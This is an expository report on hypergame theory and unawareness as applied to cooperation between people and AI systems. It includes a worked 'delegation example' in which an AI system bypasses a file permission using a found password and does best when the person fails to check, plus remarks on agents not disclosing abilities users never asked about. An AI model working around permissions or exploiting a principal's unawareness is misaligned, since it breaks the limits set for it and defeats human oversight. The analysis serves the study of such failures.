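# Cooperation between humans and AI systems that perceive different games

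## What it means for two parties to play different games

Game theory is the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. Economists, biologists and military analysts use it to work out what people, firms or states will do. Its standard models make the simplifying assumption that everyone involved agrees on who is taking part, what each can do and what each wants.

People who work with AI systems often break that assumption without noticing. Someone who asks an assistant to tidy a folder of files may think of it as a tool with two or three functions, when it may have access to the whole computer and be following a company's instructions that the user has never read. Each side can then act sensibly given its own understanding of the situation and still help produce a result that neither had considered possible. Theories of such cases all start from ordinary game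 theory and loosen one of its assumptions, so the ordinary theory has to come first.

### Games, best responses and equilibria

A game has players, a set of actions for each player, and payoffs, which are numbers that rank the possible outcomes from each player's point of view. An AI system's payoffs describe the ranking that its choices follow, whether or not the system has feelings.

The best-known game is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story about two suspects who can each inform on the other. Kovach, Gibson and Lamont (2015) retell it in *Hypergame Theory* as a cyber arms race between two nations. Each nation either disarms (the cooperative choice) or arms. In the version below, the first number in each cell is Nation A's payoff and the second is Nation B's.

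| | B disarms | B arms |
|---|---|---|
| **A disarms** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A arms** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

A player's best response is the action that gives them the highest payoff against a given choice by the other player. If B disarms, A gets 3 from disarming and 5 from arming. If B arms, A gets 0 from disarming and 1 from arming. Arming is therefore A's dominant strategy, meaning it is the better choice whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both nations arm and get 1 each, although each would have gotten 3 if both had disarmed.

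A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no player can gain by changing only their own action. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only equilibrium is for both players to arm.

Now suppose that mutual arming ends in a ruinous war, worse for each nation than being the only one to disarm. The 1s and 0s in the table swap places, and the game becomes chicken. Neither nation now has a dominant strategy, because arming is still better against a nation that disarms (5 rather than 3), but disarming is better against a nation that arms (1 rather than 0). Chicken has two pure-strategy equilibria, and in each of them one nation arms and the other disarms.

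The game also has a third equilibrium, in which both nations leave the choice partly to chance. A player who picks among actions with fixed probabilities is using a mixed strategy. The player judges it by its expected payoff, which is the average payoff weighted by the probability of each outcome. If B disarms with probability *p*, A expects 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 2*p*, from disarming, and 5*p* from arming. The two are equal when *p* is one third. If both nations disarm with probability one third, neither can do better by switching. Some games have only mixed equilibria. In rock-paper-scissors, the only equilibrium is for both players to choose at random with equal odds.

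### Common knowledge

In the prisoner's dilemma, Nation A can tell from its own payoffs alone that arming is its better choice. In most games a player needs to know more, as a small change to this one shows. Suppose the nations move in turn, with A first and B watching. If A disarms, B chooses between 3 and 5, so B arms and A gets 0. If A arms, B arms too and A gets 1. A therefore arms, but that choice now depends on A knowing B's payoffs and expecting B to act on them. If A thought B would disarm in return, A would be comparing 3 with 1, and would disarm.

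The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) finds this argument in David Hume, whose two farmers lose part of their harvests because the one whose corn ripens later won't help first without being able to count on help in return. Longer games require longer chains of the same reasoning. In the entry's four-move example, the first player needs knowledge nested four levels deep, about what the other knows about what the first knows, and so on.

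Theorists usually avoid working through the chain by assuming common knowledge. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Mutual knowledge is weaker and requires only that everyone knows the fact. The encyclopedia gives the example of a class in which every student knows that the instructor will be late, but each may think that she alone knows. When one of them says it aloud, each learns that the others know, and that they know that she knows. Lederman's *Uncommon Knowledge* describes a long tradition in economics, computer science, linguistics and philosophy which holds that people come close to common knowledge when they look at something together or have just talked about it openly. In a chat with an AI system, both parties see the same words, but they don't both see the system's other instructions or the person's reasons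 for asking.

Even common knowledge of the payoffs does not guarantee an equilibrium. In chicken, a nation does best to arm whenever it thinks the other will disarm with a probability above one third. If both think so, both arm and get 0. Neither has made an error of reasoning, but each was wrong about the other's intentions. The encyclopedia reports that if two players' rationality and their beliefs about each other's actions are also common knowledge, those beliefs form a Nash equilibrium. This condition is demanding even for parties who share a table of payoffs. When the parties work from different tables, there is no particular reason to expect an equilibrium calculated from one of them to predict what will happen.

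### Who is playing, what they can do, what they want

A party's subjective game is the interaction as that party sees it. According to *A Survey on Hypergame Theory* (Trencsenyi, Mensfelt and Stathis, 2025), subjective games can differ in any of the parts that make up a game, which are the players, the actions and the payoffs. A misperception is any difference between a subjective game and the game that an informed outsider would write down.

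The first way two games can differ is in their players. A shopper asks the chatbot on a retailer's website which of two vacuum cleaners to buy, and thinks of the exchange as a conversation between two parties. But the retailer, which has instructed the chatbot to favour its own brand, is a third party with an interest in the sale.

Each party can just as easily be wrong about which actions the other can take. A manager might ask an assistant for help with a reply to a difficult client, expecting a draft to review, when the assistant can also send the message from the manager's email account. The assistant can make a similar error by choosing what to do without considering that the manager could answer a quick question.

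A student who shows an essay to an AI tutor may want to hear what is wrong with it, while the tutor responds as if the student wanted encouragement. Both agree on who is present and what they can do, but they differ on what the student wants and therefore on which outcome is good.

These errors also combine. The shopper who overlooks the retailer will probably misread what the chatbot's recommendations are for.

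Two parties with good intentions can still fail to coordinate when they perceive different games. *Preservation of Misperceptions*, by Sasaki and Kijima, describes a couple who must decide separately whether to go to a boxing match or a concert. He prefers boxing and she prefers music, but each would rather be together than alone. Suppose he wrongly believes she has no interest in boxing, and she wrongly believes he has none in music. He then goes to the concert and she goes to the boxing match, each to be with the other. Both have chosen a best response within their own subjective game, but they spend the evening apart, which both wanted to avoid.

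### Harsanyi's types

Game theory had a way to handle missing information before anyone spoke of different games. Harsanyi (1967), in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III*, started from the problem that if two players do not know each other's payoffs, A's choice depends on what A expects B's payoffs to be, then on what A expects B to expect about A's, and so on without end. Harsanyi avoided this regress by supposing that chance assigns each player a type, which is a bundle of payoffs and information, before play starts. Each player sees only his or her own type, but everyone knows the odds of the draw. Suppose Nation B has the payoffs of chicken, and the odds are three in four that Nation A has those of the prisoner's dilemma and one in four that A has those of chicken. An A of the first type always arms, so the chance that A disarms is at most one quarter.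 Arming is better for B only if that chance is above one third, so B backs down without needing to learn A's type. The same method covers disagreements about which actions are available, because Harsanyi treats an unavailable action as one with a payoff so low that the player would never use it.

The device assumes that everyone starts from the same odds, so two players can differ in their beliefs only because they have received different private information. It also assumes that everyone knows the full list of possible types. *Hypergames and Bayesian Games* (Sasaki and Kijima, 2012) gives a case that breaks the first assumption: one party is certain that both are in a prisoner's dilemma, and the other is certain that both are in chicken. Each gives zero probability to the view the other holds. A lottery that could produce this pair of views would have to give the pair some chance, and players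 who knew its odds could not then be certain of their views.

The mistake can leave B worse off. If B thinks that A fears a war as much as B does, B may arm in the hope that A will back down. A arms regardless, and B gets 0. If B had known A's payoffs, B would have disarmed and got 1.

Harsanyi extended the theory to cover beliefs that are inconsistent in this way, so the mathematics still works if each player has their own probabilities. The second condition is harder to relax. Giving an action a very low payoff describes a player who has considered the action and ruled it out. Sasaki and Kijima point out that this is a poor description of a player who never thought of it.

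### Bennett's question

P. G. Bennett coined the word "hypergame" in 1977 for a model of parties who disagree about which game they are playing. Each party has its own subjective game, and the games are analysed together. The model was meant to explain how a decision can look irrational to an opponent and still be reasonable. As Kovach and colleagues explain, the opponent may be judging the decision by a game that the decision-maker was not playing. In *Aristotle's fallacy*, Giesen and Bennett (1979) presented the idea as a generalisation of the conventional game model and applied it to a case from the oil shipping business.

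Most early applications were analyses of past military conflicts. An analyst who already knows how a war went can look for the pair of perceived games that makes both sides' choices reasonable. This is easier than predicting the choices beforehand, so a good fit is weaker evidence that the two sides saw the conflict that way.

Sasaki and Kijima (2012) prove that any simple hypergame can be rewritten as a game with types, provided the players may assign inconsistent probabilities, and that the main equilibrium notions then give matching answers. For those notions, the advantage of hypergames is that the analyst writes down only the views the parties actually hold and need not work out what every imaginary type would do. Sasaki and Kijima also identify a stricter notion of equilibrium that existing concepts for games with types do not capture.

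Kovach and colleagues treat people, machines and AI systems as interchangeable players in their model, each with a perception that comes from sensors of some kind and the processing behind them. The mathematics requires nothing more specific, so only evidence about a given AI system can show what perception it acts on.

### What counts as cooperation

In this report, two parties cooperate when their actions together produce an outcome that both prefer to the one they would reach if neither took the other into account. Each party's actual preferences count, even if the other party is wrong about them. By this definition, the couple at the concert and the boxing match tried to cooperate but failed.

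Many of the games above are mixed-motive games, in which the parties' interests partly overlap and partly conflict. In the prisoner's dilemma, both nations prefer mutual disarmament to mutual arming, but each would rather be the only one armed. Cooperation can fail there even if both nations understand the situation perfectly, because each has an incentive to arm.

In a common-payoff game, every party receives the same payoff in every outcome, so no party can gain at another's expense. The encyclopedia's example, which comes from the economist Thomas Schelling, is a couple who lose each other in a department store. If the store has four floors, the game has four equally good equilibria, one for each floor where they might meet, and two people who choose at random will find each other only one time in four. Such a game can go wrong only through failures of knowledge or coordination, but these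 can be serious. For example, a person and an AI assistant who both want only to finish a report can still both rewrite the introduction and leave the figures unchecked.

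## How a hypergame is built and solved

We can explain why the couple spent the evening apart only by writing down both of their subjective games and comparing them. A hypergame is this collection of subjective games.

A hypergame *H* = (*N*, {*G<sub>i</sub>*}) consists of a set of players *N* and a subjective game *G<sub>i</sub>* for each player *i*. *G<sub>i</sub>* includes player *i*'s view of what the others can do and how they rank the outcomes. Trencsenyi and colleagues note that hypergame analysts usually work with rankings instead of numerical payoffs, because it is hard to put exact numbers on real outcomes. Rankings are enough to find a pure equilibrium, but mixed strategies require numerical payoffs because a player has to weigh the size of a gain against its probability.

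In the simplest hypergames, each player takes their own subjective game to be common knowledge, and only an outside analyst sees that the games differ. If an action is missing from a player's subjective game, the notation doesn't show whether the player never thought of it or ruled it out. Sasaki and Kijima point out that this distinction matters once someone takes the action, because a player who had never thought of it may then rethink the whole situation.

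### The delegation example

The payoffs in this example are invented. A person gives an AI system the job of updating a company's customer records. Partway through, the system finds that it does not have permission to open one of the files. It can ask the person for permission, stop, or work around the restriction, for instance by using a password it found in another document. The person can delegate, which means accepting the result without checking how the system got it, or check the log of what the system did. Each side chooses without knowing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the person's payoff and the second is the AI system's.

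| | Ask | Stop | Work around |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Delegate** | 4, 3 | 2, 1 | 0, 4 |
| **Check** | 3, 2 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |

Checking takes effort, so it lowers the person's payoff by 1 whenever the system asks or stops. If the system works around the restriction, checking lets the person limit the damage, which raises their payoff from 0 to 2. For the system, an undetected workaround is the best outcome and a detected one is the worst. These payoffs could describe a system whose training rewarded finished tasks and penalised only violations that someone noticed.

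The person has never thought of the workaround, so their subjective game is the table without its last column. In that game, the person does better by delegating than by checking, and the system does better by asking than by stopping, regardless of what the other does. The only equilibrium is Delegate/Ask, with payoffs of 4 and 3.

The full game has no pure equilibrium. If the person delegates, the system does best to work around the restriction, and the person then does best to check. But if the person checks, the system does best to ask, and the person then does best to delegate, which starts the cycle again. Stopping is never the system's best choice, because asking always gives it a higher payoff.

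There is a mixed equilibrium. If the person delegates with probability *p* and otherwise checks, the system expects 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from asking and 4*p* from working around. These are equal when *p* = 2/3. If the system asks with probability *q* and otherwise works around, the person expects 4*q* from delegating and 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*) = 2 + *q* from checking. These are equal when *q* = 2/3. At this equilibrium, each side expects 8/3, or about 2.67. Both would do better at Delegate/Ask, but it stops being an equilibrium once both sides know about the workaround.

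### Perceptual functions

In 1988, Wang, Hipel and Fraser introduced a notation for comparing players' views. As Trencsenyi and colleagues present it, a perceptual function *f<sub>i</sub>* takes some part of another player's game and returns player *i*'s image of it. Player *i* under-perceives that part if the image leaves something out, and over-perceives it if the image adds something. Other errors, such as a wrong ranking of outcomes, have no special name.

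In the delegation example, the person under-perceives the system's actions, because the person's image of them contains only Ask and Stop. If the person also wrongly thought that the system could undo its own changes, they would be over-perceiving its actions at the same time.

Wang, Hipel and Fraser also separated the options a player has from the strategies the player considers using. An AI system may have access to a password but never consider a plan that uses it. An outsider who lists everything the system could technically do would then get its subjective game wrong too.

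Perceptual functions can be nested. The person's image of the system's actions is *f*<sub>person</sub>(actions), and the system's image of that image is *f*<sub>AI</sub>(*f*<sub>person</sub>(actions)). This nested image correctly contains two actions if the system chooses as though the person has overlooked the workaround, and wrongly contains all three if it chooses as though the person sees the full table.

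### The levels, solved on the same numbers

The level of a hypergame is the depth of this nesting. At level 0 everyone sees the same game, and ordinary game theory applies. Below, saying that an AI system "assumes" or "expects" something means only that its choices fit that assumption.

At level 1, the person and the system see different games, and neither suspects it. The person delegates, expecting the system to ask. The system uses the full table and assumes the person sees it too, so it asks with probability 2/3 and works around the restriction with probability 1/3. The person's expected payoff is 4 × 2/3 = 8/3, and the system's is 3 × 2/3 + 4 × 1/3 = 10/3.

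At level 2, at least one player knows that the views differ. Each player now has a hypergame in mind, made up of the games they think the others are playing. Suppose the system correctly models the person as unaware of the workaround. It then predicts that the person will delegate, and its best response is to work around the restriction. The person gets 0 and the system gets 4.

At level 3, at least one player knows that another player knows they perceive different games. For example, the person may have found out about the workaround and know that the system still treats them as unaware of it. The person then expects a workaround and checks, which gives payoffs of 2 and 0.

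| Situation | Person's choice | AI system's choice | Payoffs (person, AI) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both see the full game | Delegate with probability 2/3 | Ask with probability 2/3, otherwise work around | 8/3, 8/3 |
| Level 1 | Delegate | Ask with probability 2/3, otherwise work around | 8/3, 10/3 |
| Level 2 | Delegate | Work around | 0, 4 |
| Level 3 | Check | Work around | 2, 0 |

At level 1, the person's ignorance causes no loss compared with the game in which both see everything, because the system's mixed strategy makes delegating and checking equally good for the person. The loss arises at level 2, where the system takes the person's ignorance into account when choosing.

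Theorists can add levels without limit. Trencsenyi and colleagues stop at level 3, partly because experiments suggest that people seldom reason more than three steps deep and partly to keep the models manageable.

### Strong and weak equilibrium

The solutions above come from working out each party's choice separately. Hypergame theorists also define two kinds of equilibrium for a whole combination of actions, which *Hypergame Rationalisability* (Trencsenyi, 2025) calls the strong and the weak hypergame Nash equilibrium. A combination is a strong equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium in every player's subjective game, and a weak one if each player's own action belongs to some Nash equilibrium of that player's subjective game.

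The names vary between papers. Sasaki and Kijima call the weak form a "hyper Nash equilibrium" and the strong form a "stable hyper Nash equilibrium", while Trencsenyi and colleagues use "hypergame Nash equilibrium" only for the strong form.

The delegation example has no strong equilibrium, because the only equilibrium of the person's game, Delegate/Ask, isn't an equilibrium of the full game on which the system bases its choices. At level 1, the only weak equilibrium has the person delegate and the system choose Ask with probability 2/3 and Work around with probability 1/3. At level 2, the analyst can narrow the system's subjective game to the one choice the system predicts the person will make, Delegate. The system's equilibrium action in that smaller game is Work around, so Delegate/Work around is a weak equilibrium.

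A weak equilibrium always exists in a hypergame with finitely many players and actions if the players can use mixed strategies. Sasaki, Kobayashi and Kijima proved this in *Mixed Extension of Hypergames and Its Applications to Inspection Games* by extending Nash's theorem. A strong equilibrium is not guaranteed to exist.

In a strong equilibrium, all the players see the others do what they expected, so nobody has a reason to doubt their own view. The outcome can still be a poor one. In one example from Sasaki and Kijima, two players both rank the same outcome first, and it would be an equilibrium if neither were mistaken. But one player wrongly thinks that the other will prefer a different action whatever the first player does, and so never chooses the action needed to reach that outcome. The only strong equilibrium is an outcome that both players rank third out of four.

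Sasaki and Kijima also proved a limit on the strong form. If everyone knows which actions exist, and players can be wrong about each other's payoffs but not their own, then every strong equilibrium is also a Nash equilibrium of the base game, the game they would be playing without any errors. In a strong equilibrium, no player can gain by switching actions in their own subjective game. Each player's own payoffs are the same in the base game, so no player can gain by switching there either.

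The weak form rules out much less. Suppose this time that the couple understand each other perfectly. Their shared game has two pure equilibria, one with both at the boxing match and one with both at the concert. If he chooses boxing from the first and she chooses the concert from the second, they end up in different places, but the result still counts as a weak equilibrium. An analyst who finds a weak equilibrium in which people fail to meet therefore can't conclude that a misperception kept them apart.

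Sasaki and Kijima (2012) point out that players need not choose an equilibrium action, even if they are rational and take their subjective game to be common knowledge. They need only choose an action that they can justify by some consistent set of beliefs about the other players.

### Small errors about payoffs

Players can misperceive a game even when they know all the options. Sasaki and colleagues study a traveller who can bring wine through an airport legally or illegally, and customs officers who can check or not. As in the full delegation game, the only equilibrium is mixed. With the numbers used in the study, the traveller breaks the law with probability 10/19, or about 53%, and the officers check with probability 6/50, or 12%.

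If the traveller overestimates the officers' cost of checking by 2 units, the traveller expects them to be more reluctant to check, and the probability of illegal import rises to 12/19, or about 63%. If the officers underestimate the traveller's gain from undetected smuggling by 3 units, they check with probability 3/47, or about 6%. Sasaki and colleagues prove that mixed equilibria of this kind move continuously as the errors grow, so even a small error changes behaviour slightly. They suggest that officers could use this by appearing strict, so that travellers underestimate the officers' cost of checking.

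The same calculation works for the delegation example. Suppose the person does know about the workaround, but thinks an undetected one is worth 5 to the system when it is really worth 4. The person then delegates with probability 1/2 instead of 2/3. If the system keeps asking with probability 2/3, the person's excessive suspicion lowers the system's expected payoff from 8/3 to 7/3 but leaves the person's own at 8/3.

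### Stability when the other side can respond

The definition of a Nash equilibrium holds the other players' actions fixed. In many real conflicts the others can respond, and a player who foresees the response may decide not to switch actions. Niall Fraser and Keith Hipel based a method for analysing hypergames on this idea. For each player, the analyst ranks the outcomes from best to worst, then works out whether the player would want to leave each one.

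An outcome is stable for a player who can't reach a better one alone. If the player can, the outcome is still "sequentially stable" when the other side can respond to each such improvement in a way that doesn't hurt the responder and leaves the player no better off than before.

In the full delegation game, the system could gain by moving from Delegate/Ask to Delegate/Work around. But the person could respond by checking, which would raise the person's payoff from 0 to 2 and cut the system's to 0. Delegate/Ask is therefore sequentially stable, although it isn't a Nash equilibrium. Check/Ask is stable too, because a person who switched to delegating would risk a workaround and a payoff of 0.

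Kovach and colleagues explain that when a player doesn't perceive an outcome, the analyst counts it as stable for that player, because players can't decide to move away from an outcome they don't see. They call it a strategic surprise when a game contains such an outcome.

Delegate/Work around is such an outcome for the person, and it is also the outcome the system most prefers. At level 1 it is stable for both sides, but so is Delegate/Ask, because the possibility of a check may deter the system from working around, even though the check would never happen. At level 2 the system no longer takes that check into account, and only Delegate/Work around is stable.

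*Solution concepts in hypergames* (Wang, Fraser and Hipel, 1989) compares several versions of stability. According to Kovach and colleagues, it shows that every level of hypergame has a sequentially stable outcome. The analyst needs only rankings to find one, whereas the full delegation game has no pure Nash equilibrium to find. But the analyst has to assume that the other side can respond in time. If the system has already sent the customer records to the wrong address, a check the next morning may come too late to give either side the payoffs in the table.

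### Vane's normal form and the fear of being outguessed

The methods above describe everyone's view from the outside, but Russell Vane developed a version for a single decision-maker who is unsure what the opponent is thinking. His hypergame normal form, originally meant for military planning, starts from the full payoff table. Above the table, the decision-maker lists several guesses about how the opponent will play, each with a probability. One guess is always that the opponent plays the equilibrium of the full game. Others may describe an opponent who sees only some of the actions.

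Here is a simplified version for the delegation example, with the AI system as the decision-maker. The guesses get equal weight, again for illustration.

| | Weight | Delegate | Check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guess: the person overlooks the workaround | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| Guess: the person sees the full game | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |
| **Weighted average** | | **5/6** | **1/6** |
| System's payoff from Ask | | 3 | 2 |
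| System's payoff from Stop | | 1 | 1 |
| System's payoff from Work around | | 4 | 0 |

Asking gives the system 17/6, or about 2.83, against the weighted average, and working around gives it 10/3, or about 3.33. Working around also matches the equilibrium mixture against a person who sees the full game, since both give 8/3. Vane calls a strategy fully effective if it passes both comparisons. But a fully effective strategy can still have a very low payoff, and this one leaves the system with 0 if the person checks.

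Vane therefore added a parameter *g*, the "fear of being outguessed". It is the probability, in the decision-maker's view, that the opponent will find the best counter to the chosen strategy. The hypergame expected utility of a strategy is

HEU = (1 − *g*) × EU + *g* × *G*,

where EU is the expected payoff against the weighted average and *G* is the payoff in the worst case. For working around this comes to (1 − *g*) × 10/3, because the worst case is 0. For asking it is (1 − *g*) × 17/6 + 2*g*. The two are equal when *g* is 1/5. If the system's model gives the person more than a one in five chance of outguessing it, asking is the better choice.

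This differs somewhat from Vane's general finding. Kovach and colleagues report that the best strategy depends on *g*. When *g* is low, it is the simple best response to the decision-maker's beliefs. Over a short middle range, it is the equilibrium of the smaller game that the opponent seems to be playing. Once *g* passes a crossover point, it is the equilibrium mixture of the full game.

In Trencsenyi and colleagues' rock-paper-scissors example, a player believes there is a 50% chance that the opponent can't play scissors, a 25% chance that they play like real online players, and a 25% chance that they play the equilibrium strategy. On average, this opponent plays scissors about 17% of the time, so paper is the best response, with an expected payoff of about 0.25. If the opponent anticipates paper and plays scissors, the player's payoff is −1. Choosing at random has an expected payoff of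 0 whatever the opponent does, so it is the better strategy when *g* is above about 0.2.

In a game of pure conflict like this one, the equilibrium mixture is also the safest choice. In the delegation game the interests partly overlap, and the system's safest action is to ask, which guarantees it a payoff of at least 2. A cautious system would reach the outcome the person hoped for, even though the person never knew there was a risk.

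The formula doesn't supply the weights or the value of *g*. Trencsenyi and colleagues note that nobody has yet found a general way for a program to fill in Vane's table as a situation develops.

### Working backwards from an outcome

Trencsenyi automates the search for views that would explain a known outcome with a program. Given a base game and the outcome, the program first generates all the subjective games that each player might have had in mind, within any limits the analyst sets. It then keeps only the combinations in which the outcome is a strong or a weak hypergame equilibrium, whichever the analyst asked for. The program is written in a logic language, in which the programmer states the rules and a solver returns every combination that satisfies them.

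One of the test cases is mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, with the same payoffs as the arms race between Nations A and B. Everyone knows which actions exist, so the subjective games can differ only in how the players rank the outcomes. Trencsenyi allows four rankings, based on a sociological theory of attitudes towards others:

- A self-interested player likes best to defect against a cooperator, then mutual cooperation, then mutual defection, and likes least to cooperate against a defector.
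- An altruistic player has the self-interested order with its top and bottom outcomes exchanged.
- A hostile player also likes best to defect against a cooperator, but prefers mutual defection to mutual cooperation.
- A cooperative player puts mutual cooperation first and otherwise ranks the outcomes as a self-interested player does.

Mutual cooperation is an equilibrium only if each player prefers it to defecting against a cooperator. Of the four rankings, only the altruistic and cooperative ones meet this condition. A subjective game contains the player's own ranking and the ranking the player attributes to the opponent, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium in 2 × 2 = 4 subjective games. Each player can have any of these four, so cooperation is a strong equilibrium in 4 × 4 = 16 level-2 hypergames. For level 1, Trencsenyi assumes that players expect others to share their attitude. Only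 two of these four subjective games fit that assumption, and they combine into 2 × 2 = 4 hypergames.

The result is correct, but it depends very little on misperception. In all 16 hypergames both players prefer mutual cooperation to exploiting the other, so neither has prisoner's dilemma preferences. They can be wrong only about whether the other is altruistic or cooperative, and that error doesn't change what they do. If the players kept their original preferences and were wrong only about each other's, Sasaki and Kijima's theorem would rule out cooperation as a strong equilibrium.

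An outcome can't be a strong equilibrium if one side's subjective game leaves out the action that the other side took. Only a weak equilibrium can explain such an outcome, as in Trencsenyi's second test case, the fall of France in 1940. The same applies to a workaround that takes the person by surprise.

### Can suitable beliefs justify any outcome?

An analyst who is free to choose everyone's beliefs may be able to make any outcome look reasonable, and the explanation would then be empty. In the delegation example, the person might think that the system can take any one, any two or all three of its actions, which makes seven possible views. With the payoffs fixed, delegating is part of an equilibrium, pure or mixed, in six of them, so an observer who sees the person delegate could explain it with any of the six. The exception is the view that the system can only work around the restriction.

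Similar results exist for games with types. According to a theorem in *The scope of the hypothesis of Bayesian equilibrium*, an analyst can present almost any behaviour that avoids dominated actions as an equilibrium by changing the sizes of the players' payoffs, without changing how anyone ranks the outcomes. This is awkward for hypergame analysts, who often specify only the rankings. Zambrano shows in *Testable implications of subjective expected utility theory* that if the analyst knows neither the payoffs nor the beliefs, any sequence of actions is consistent with maximising expected payoff.

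Zambrano concludes that the content of a prediction depends on what the analyst already knows about the decision, and this is also the best answer to the objection. With the payoffs fixed, some behaviour in the delegation example has no explanation. The system never stops if it can ask, whatever it expects from the person. A person who has overlooked the workaround never checks, because checking is then worse in every case. If people did check, the analyst would have to reject either the assumed payoffs or the assumption that they had overlooked the workaround.

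The theorem about strong equilibria sets a similar limit, since errors about other people's payoffs can't turn an outcome into a strong equilibrium if it isn't one in the base game. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* studies games whose players start from different probabilities, as they do in simple hypergames, and attempts to show that it is not true, "despite what is sometimes claimed", that anything can happen in such games.

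The objection is also much weaker if the analyst learns the beliefs independently of the outcome. This is sometimes practical with AI systems. A researcher can ask people what they think an assistant can do before they use it, then compare their answers with the assistant's list of tools.

### How often hypergames run inside agents

Analysts have mostly used hypergames to describe other people's decisions. A software agent can also use one itself, by modeling how others see the situation and acting on that model. Trencsenyi and colleagues looked for work of this kind. As of April 2026, their Google Scholar search for "hypergame theory" returned 380 results. They removed duplicates, papers in other languages, surveys, and 202 papers that mentioned hypergames without really using them, which left 123. Of these, 74 took only the analyst's point of view. In the other 49, the hypergame affected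 what an agent did or how it reasoned.

Even among these papers, nearly half are theoretical, and only three explain how the agent itself is built. Of the 15 papers that Trencsenyi and colleagues class as practical, 9 use simplified models instead of a full hypergame. Cybersecurity is the most common field, and it includes every paper that relies on Vane's normal form. A typical problem is where to place decoys so that an attacker misjudges a network. In that kind of work, the designer tries to keep the other side misinformed.

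Only a handful of the papers involve large language models, with tasks such as guessing games and inferring alliances from a conversation. A few robotics studies, including one on planning routes for automated vehicles among human drivers, probably come closest to everyday cooperation between people and machines. Trencsenyi and colleagues list misalignment between humans and agents among the field's unexplored opportunities. Their search would have missed studies of the same problem under another name, and economists have a separate literature on players who are unaware of some of their options. Within hypergame theory, though, very little research concerns a person and an AI system who would both gain from correcting a misunderstanding.

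## Games in which one side is unaware of an option

Economists and computer scientists have developed a separate theory for games in which a player has never thought of an action, a case that hypergame notation doesn't mark. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) describes unawareness as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. Someone who is unaware of a possibility doesn't have it in mind at all, which is different from not knowing which of several possibilities is true.

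### Why unawareness is not a probability of zero

The person in the delegation example has never thought of a workaround, so they have no opinion about whether the system will use one. Describing them as giving the workaround a probability of zero would be wrong, because a person who gives zero to "the system will work around the restriction" must give one to "the system will not", and should be willing to bet on it.

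*Awareness-Dependent Subjective Expected Utility* (Schipper, 2011) uses choices to distinguish being unaware of an event from giving it zero probability. An event is null for a person if changing what they would receive in that event never changes what they choose. A person is unaware of an event if and only if both the event and its negation are null. If they merely give the event zero probability, its negation is not null. A researcher can't test for unawareness by asking about the event, because the question would make the person aware of it.

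The difference can also change what people do. *Dynamic Unawareness and Rationalizable Behavior* (Heifetz, Meier and Schipper, 2009) gives the example of a decision maker who chooses between two policies on an expert's advice. Policy 0 is right in normal conditions and policy 1 in abnormal ones, and only the expert can observe the conditions. Each of them loses 1 if the decision maker chooses the wrong policy, and the expert loses a further 10 for a false recommendation.

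Suppose the expert recommends policy 1. A decision maker who had given abnormal conditions a probability of zero can infer that conditions must be abnormal, because the expert would not accept a loss of 10 to lie, and so follows the advice. A decision maker who has never conceived of abnormal conditions can't find this explanation, concludes that the expert is behaving irrationally, and stays with policy 0. Heifetz and colleagues add that a surprised decision maker might also reject good advice because of a wrong explanation, for example that the expert now gains from policy 1 at the decision maker's expense.

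Being unaware of an option is also different from being unable to use it. In another of their examples, two friends choose separately between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert. If they meet at Bach, the first friend gets 3 and the second gets 1. At Stravinsky the payoffs are reversed, and if the friends miss each other, both get 0. There is also a Mozart concert, which the second friend would choose whatever the first one did. Meeting there would give the first friend 2.

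Suppose the Mozart concert is in a distant town, and the second friend can go only by borrowing the first friend's car. If the first friend keeps the car, the second can infer that the first gave up a payoff of 2 in the hope of getting 3, so the second goes to the Bach concert. Now suppose the Mozart concert is nearby but the second friend hasn't heard of it. If the first friend doesn't mention it, the second doesn't realise there was anything to mention, and so infers nothing from the silence.

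Heifetz and colleagues show that a common defence against selective disclosure can fail when the receiver is unaware of some of the things the information could be about. The defence is to assume the worst about anything left out, which can push a sender who can prove what they say into revealing everything. A user who treats an evasive answer about an AI system's file access as bad news is still unprotected if the system doesn't mention an ability they never thought to ask about.

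### Halpern and Rêgo's construction

*Extensive Games with Possibly Unaware Players* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2007) begins with a game in which player A can stop, which gives each player 1, or continue. If A continues, player B can go left, which gives A 2 and B 3, or right, which gives A 0 and B 2. In one Nash equilibrium, A continues and B goes left. But if A doesn't know that B can go left, A stops, because continuing seems to lead only to a payoff of 0.

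Halpern and Rêgo describe such cases with what they call an augmented game. They take the game tree, a diagram of every possible sequence of moves, and record at each move which sequences the player making it is aware of.

One augmented game, the modeller's game Γ<sup>m</sup>, describes the situation as an all-knowing outsider would, including how each player's awareness changes during play. The set *G* contains this game and all the others needed to describe what players believe, what they believe other players believe, and so on.

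A mapping *F* connects these games. For each decision point in each game in *G*, *F* gives the game that the player moving there believes is the real one, and the points in that game where the player thinks they might be. The triple (*G*, Γ<sup>m</sup>, *F*) is a game with awareness.

The mapping must give each player a believed game that contains exactly the sequences of moves the player is aware of. Nobody in that game can be aware of more than the player is, since people can't attribute to others an idea they don't have themselves. Players also can't forget a move they were once aware of.

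Halpern and Rêgo later relax the assumption that all the games in *G* come from the same underlying game. Players can then disagree about payoffs or about whose turn it is, as they can in a hypergame.

### Generalized Nash equilibrium

In ordinary game theory, a strategy is a plan for every situation a player might face. A player can't plan for situations that involve moves they have never thought of. Halpern and Rêgo therefore give each player a separate local strategy for each game the player might come to believe is the real one. The local strategy σ<sub>*i*,Γ′</sub> is what player *i* does when *i* thinks the real game is Γ′.

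A collection σ of local strategies is a generalized Nash equilibrium if, for every player *i*, every game Γ′ that *i* might believe in, and every alternative local strategy *s*,

EU<sub>*i*,Γ′</sub>(σ) ≥ EU<sub>*i*,Γ′</sub>(σ with *s* in place of σ<sub>*i*,Γ′</sub>).

EU<sub>*i*,Γ′</sub> is the player's expected payoff calculated within Γ′, even if Γ′ is not the real game. The definition treats one player with two different views as two separate agents. Halpern and Rêgo defend this by arguing that a player who learns of a new move can no longer change their earlier moves, and could not have prepared for a change they didn't foresee.

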